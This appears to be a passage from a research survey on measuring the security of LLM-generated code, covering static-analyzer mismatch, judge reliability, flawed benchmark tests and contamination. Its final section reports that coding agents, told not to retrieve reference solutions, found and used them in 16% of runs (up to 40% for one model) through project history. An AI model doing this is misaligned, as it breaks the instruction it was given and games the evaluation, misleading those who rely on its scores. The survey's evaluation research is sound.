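The benchmarks differ in how often analyzers flag code. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, selected because analyzers flag typical solutions, and GPT-5.1 judges both function and security. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with tests for both. The researchers also took 84 single-file Python tasks from BaxBench. The table covers the working programs that models wrote without guidance and gives ranges across the models. Its BaxBench figures leave out the smallest model, which wrote only 12 working backends.

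| | Insecure | Flagged | Insecure among flagged | Flagged among insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 46–58% | 76–90% | 48–61% | 80–94% |
| SecEvalPlus | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% | 4–6% |
| BaxBench | 41–61% | 34–37% | 39–68% | 32–42% |

On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged most working programs, including 70% to 86% of the secure ones. The share of insecure programs was only two or three percentage points higher among the flagged programs than among all working programs. On SecEvalPlus, fixing every reported problem perfectly would leave over 94% of the insecure working programs unchanged. *SPLASH* (2026) likewise reports that static analysis misses most working but insecure programs on tasks with executable tests.

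The next table gives two joint scores for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. "Secure" is the share of programs that work and are secure according to the benchmark's own oracle, and "clean" is the share that work and that neither Semgrep nor Bandit flags.

| | RiskyPy: secure | Clean | SecEvalPlus: secure | Clean | BaxBench: secure | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 79.8% | 38.9% | 43.3% |
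| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 26.5% | 31.2% | 81.2% | 37.7% | 43.7% |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 53.9% | 31.2% | 81.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 8.2% | 29.3% | 79.5% | 38.1% | 40.5% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 22.4% | 34.3% | 80.0% | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Steering | 64.4% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 80.7% | 28.6% | 44.8% |

For code generated without guidance, the analyzers put the joint score 42 points too low on RiskyPy and 48 points too high on SecEvalPlus, if the benchmarks' oracles are right. They also get the direction of some changes wrong. On RiskyPy, Comment more than doubled the clean score while the secure score fell by seven points, although that fall could be due to chance. Four interventions (Comment, Steering, FDSP and a version of FDSP that uses Semgrep) were each compared with the unguided model on RiskyPy, for all three models. All 12 comparisons showed a significant gain in working, clean programs,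 but only two showed a significant gain in working, secure ones.

On DeepSeek, Steering added 11.9 points and FDSP added 13.7. Steering lowered the share of working programs from 96.3% to 82.2%, so its gain came from security. Self-Refine gained 11.0 points without an analyzer, so criticism from any source may have produced much of the benefit. No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark.

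Steering's ten-point loss on BaxBench comes mostly from one rule. The task requires the server to accept connections from outside its container:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

Semgrep flags this address as too open. A model that follows the warning typically substitutes an address that only the container can reach, so the functional tests fail and the exploits can't connect either. The models kept the required address in only four of 83 cases where the rule fired and the backend written without guidance had worked, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The researchers call this overcompliance and recommend removing such alerts before the model receives them.

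Other rules led to real repairs. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one is a small local change. DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2 cases. Removing a call to `eval` usually means restructuring the code. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as the unguided model, while PromSec used up to 24 times as many. But running the analyzer after every line takes time, and Steering made DeepSeek 3.4 to 9.6 times slower.

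### Model judges and human reviewers

Two software engineers checked the RiskyPy judge, GPT-5.1, by labelling the same 50 programs as secure or not. They agreed with each other on 33 programs, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 28 of those. Across all 50, the judge's labels matched one engineer's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%.

The judge's verdicts thus fall within the range of human disagreement, but that range is wide. One engineer considered 30 programs secure and the other 17, so the same code had a security rate of 60% or 34%, depending on the engineer. The 26-point difference is about twice the largest gain from guidance. If a judge's strictness is constant, it matters less for comparisons when the same judge scores both methods, but it still makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

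Security verdicts are more reliable when they answer a narrower question. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had two trained reviewers check generated programs only for the weakness that each task targets, and a faculty expert settled disputes. The verdicts of Semgrep and CodeQL often differed from the resulting labels for 1,080 programs. Yu and colleagues also defined the harmful effect of each attack in advance. Their automatic verdicts agreed with manual exploitation in 95.7% of audited cases. Agreement beyond chance was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the two engineers. This approach requires expert work on every task, and each verdict covers only the attack that the expert prepared.

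Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, proposes checking code with several analyzers and, where feasible, dynamic tests, and having people review only the disputed or high-impact cases. The paper sets out a framework and reports no measurements.

### Security tests that pass code without testing it

Dynamic tests observe what a program does, but some benchmarks count a test that never finished as a success. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the October 2026 study that gave models written security requirements, examined this problem in BaxBench and DualGauge.

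Each BaxBench scenario runs only one to four security tests. In two of the 28 scenarios, these tests end without a result by design, so they can never confirm that an application is secure. But the joint score treats a working backend as secure whenever no exploit succeeded. In one run, whose prompt named the weaknesses to avoid, all security tests finished for 21 backends. Exploits broke into four of them, and the other 17 withstood every attack. The run's joint score was 23 of 28, so at least six of the backends counted as working and secure had not completed their security tests.

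In the study, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for 59 Python tasks from DualGauge. With the written requirements, the number of programs that passed all security tests rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed all functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance.

That last comparison initially gave the opposite result because of a bug in DualGauge's software. The software inserted an import above a line that must come first in Python, which stopped 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements from starting. Before the repair, only 11 of the 59 passed both kinds of test, one fewer than without the requirements. After a three-line correction, six more programs passed both with the requirements than without them.

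The security count rose only from 44 to 46. Only 37 programs had started before the repair, so at least seven had passed every security test without running. DualGauge's judge, here GPT-4o, had approved them based on their code. This still happened on two tasks after the repair.

The judge also made mistakes about code that did run. One security test checked whether a program limits its work when given a request for the Fibonacci number at position 10^15. The version without requirements ran until the software stopped it after 60 seconds, but the judge passed it. On another task, the program correctly rejected an SQL injection, but the judge returned no verdict on 12 tests, which DualGauge counts as failures.

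Yu and colleagues avoid this kind of false pass by requiring the attack to run to completion without producing its harmful effect. If the test environment fails, they rerun the test and record no verdict until the environment works. This method takes computing time and requires a precise definition of success for each attack.

### Functional tests that reject secure code

Functional tests can also penalise security directly. In one BaxBench run, the backends written with security requirements failed six tasks that those written without them had passed. Two had genuine errors. The other four were stricter than the tests expected:

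- One refused to start with the 11-character application secret that the benchmark supplies.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a login request that contained a field missing from the specification.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

The rejected login counted against the program twice, because one of the security tests had to log in the same way and ended without a result.

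To see how much these values mattered, the study retested the code from two runs using longer passwords and secrets, and card numbers that pass the standard checksum. The table shows how many backends out of 28 were both working and secure.

| | FastAPI: without requirements | With requirements | Flask: without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test values | 17 | 16 | 19 | 17 |
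| Corrected test values | 17 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

With the corrected test values, the FastAPI backends written with requirements went from one task behind to three ahead. Only backends written with requirements improved, because only they had enforced the rules. The corrected values also revealed that one scenario's backends stored a secret unprotected, a flaw the original tests had missed in every version.

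A difference of three tasks out of 28 could be due to chance. The study's author also chose the corrections after seeing the results and wrote the manual that the requirements came from. The rerun shows that BaxBench's test values can determine whether a small difference is positive or negative, but it doesn't establish that the requirements help.

The same conflict appeared on DualGauge. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all security tests, 17 failed a functional test. The author attributes seven of these failures to rules that the tests weren't designed for, four to details missing from the task description, four to the software that ran the tests and two to errors in the generated code. Nobody else checked these attributions. A second reviewer could check 17 failures with little effort, but on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, every failure would need a second review.

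Functional tests can also be too lenient. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) relies on each project's own test suite and assumes that active projects maintain good ones. It acknowledges that these suites may not fully cover tasks that add new features, so a program that lacks the feature could pass.

### Tests tied to one solution

Generating tests from a reference solution, as Dai and colleagues did for SecCodePLT+, takes less work than writing them by hand. The researchers inspected the generated inputs and corrected faulty tests, but any choice in the reference solution can still become a requirement. If the reference returns an empty result for a malformed file name and a model's program raises an error, the program fails the test even when the task allows either. Security interventions often add input checks of this kind, so these false failures may lower the altered model's score more than the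 base model's.

Security tests taken from a historical fix can also reject safe programs. If a project stopped unauthorised access by redirecting the visitor, its test may require a redirect and fail an equally safe program that returns an error. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model write tests that check the effect of an attack, so any response that keeps the visitor out passes. Similarly, *SPLASH* tests password storage by checking that two hashes of the same password differ, whichever function produced them.

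Where human-written security tests existed for comparison, secure solutions failed the *AuraForge* tests 83% less often. The researchers accept a set of tests only if at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. This doesn't prove that a third, quite different secure solution would pass. To check that, Yu and colleagues add an independently written secure solution, which means implementing every task once more.

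The new tests were also better for training. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with them, it gained 6.2 points on security and 19.7 on function, compared with 4.4 and 14.9 with the human-written tests.

Tests hidden from the model address a different fault, where a program satisfies only the examples the model was given. In SecTDD, they caught a sizeable minority of such programs. However, each task needs a second set of tests, which can be as narrow as the first.

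### Prompts that name the tested weakness

A prompt can raise a security score by revealing what the tests will check. BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5 cover three prompts:

| Prompt | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Reminder that names the weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

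Naming the weaknesses in the prompt added only 2.5 points to secure-pass@1 beyond the general reminder, because fewer backends worked. The share of working code that was secure rose more, but that gain covers only the weaknesses on the list. In one scenario, a test sent a regular expression that takes extremely long to process. The backend generated from the prompt that named this danger passed, while the one generated from 41 written requirements that didn't mention it failed.

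The tests give no credit for protection against anything else. With the written requirements, 16 of 28 backends limited how many requests or resources a client could use, compared with none under the other two prompts. A text search found these limits, but it can't show whether they work. A control run with the general reminder avoids this problem because the reminder reveals nothing about the tests.

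### Answers available to the model

Many tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the official solution in training. SecureVibeBench argues that memorization would hardly help with such complex tasks but doesn't measure its effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) measures it on 36 C and C++ tasks from SecRepoBench. Thirteen of the 313 programs reproduced a block of the reference solution, and excluding the affected tasks shifted the measured changes by at most three points. Contamination of this kind was therefore small, although a model can also remember the idea of a fix without copying its text.

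Agents can also look up the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which agents had the project's history and network access but were explicitly told not to retrieve the reference solution. They found that agents had found and used it in 16% of runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs, mostly through the project's history. Some recovered the code from installed copies of the same package.

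Hiding only the commits that contained the answer didn't work, because agents found related code in the remaining history. So the researchers delete the whole history and all local copies of the solution and block internet access, much as Wu and colleagues do. This removes the known routes to the answer, but also information that programmers normally use, so the score measures the agent in a more restricted setting than people use it in.
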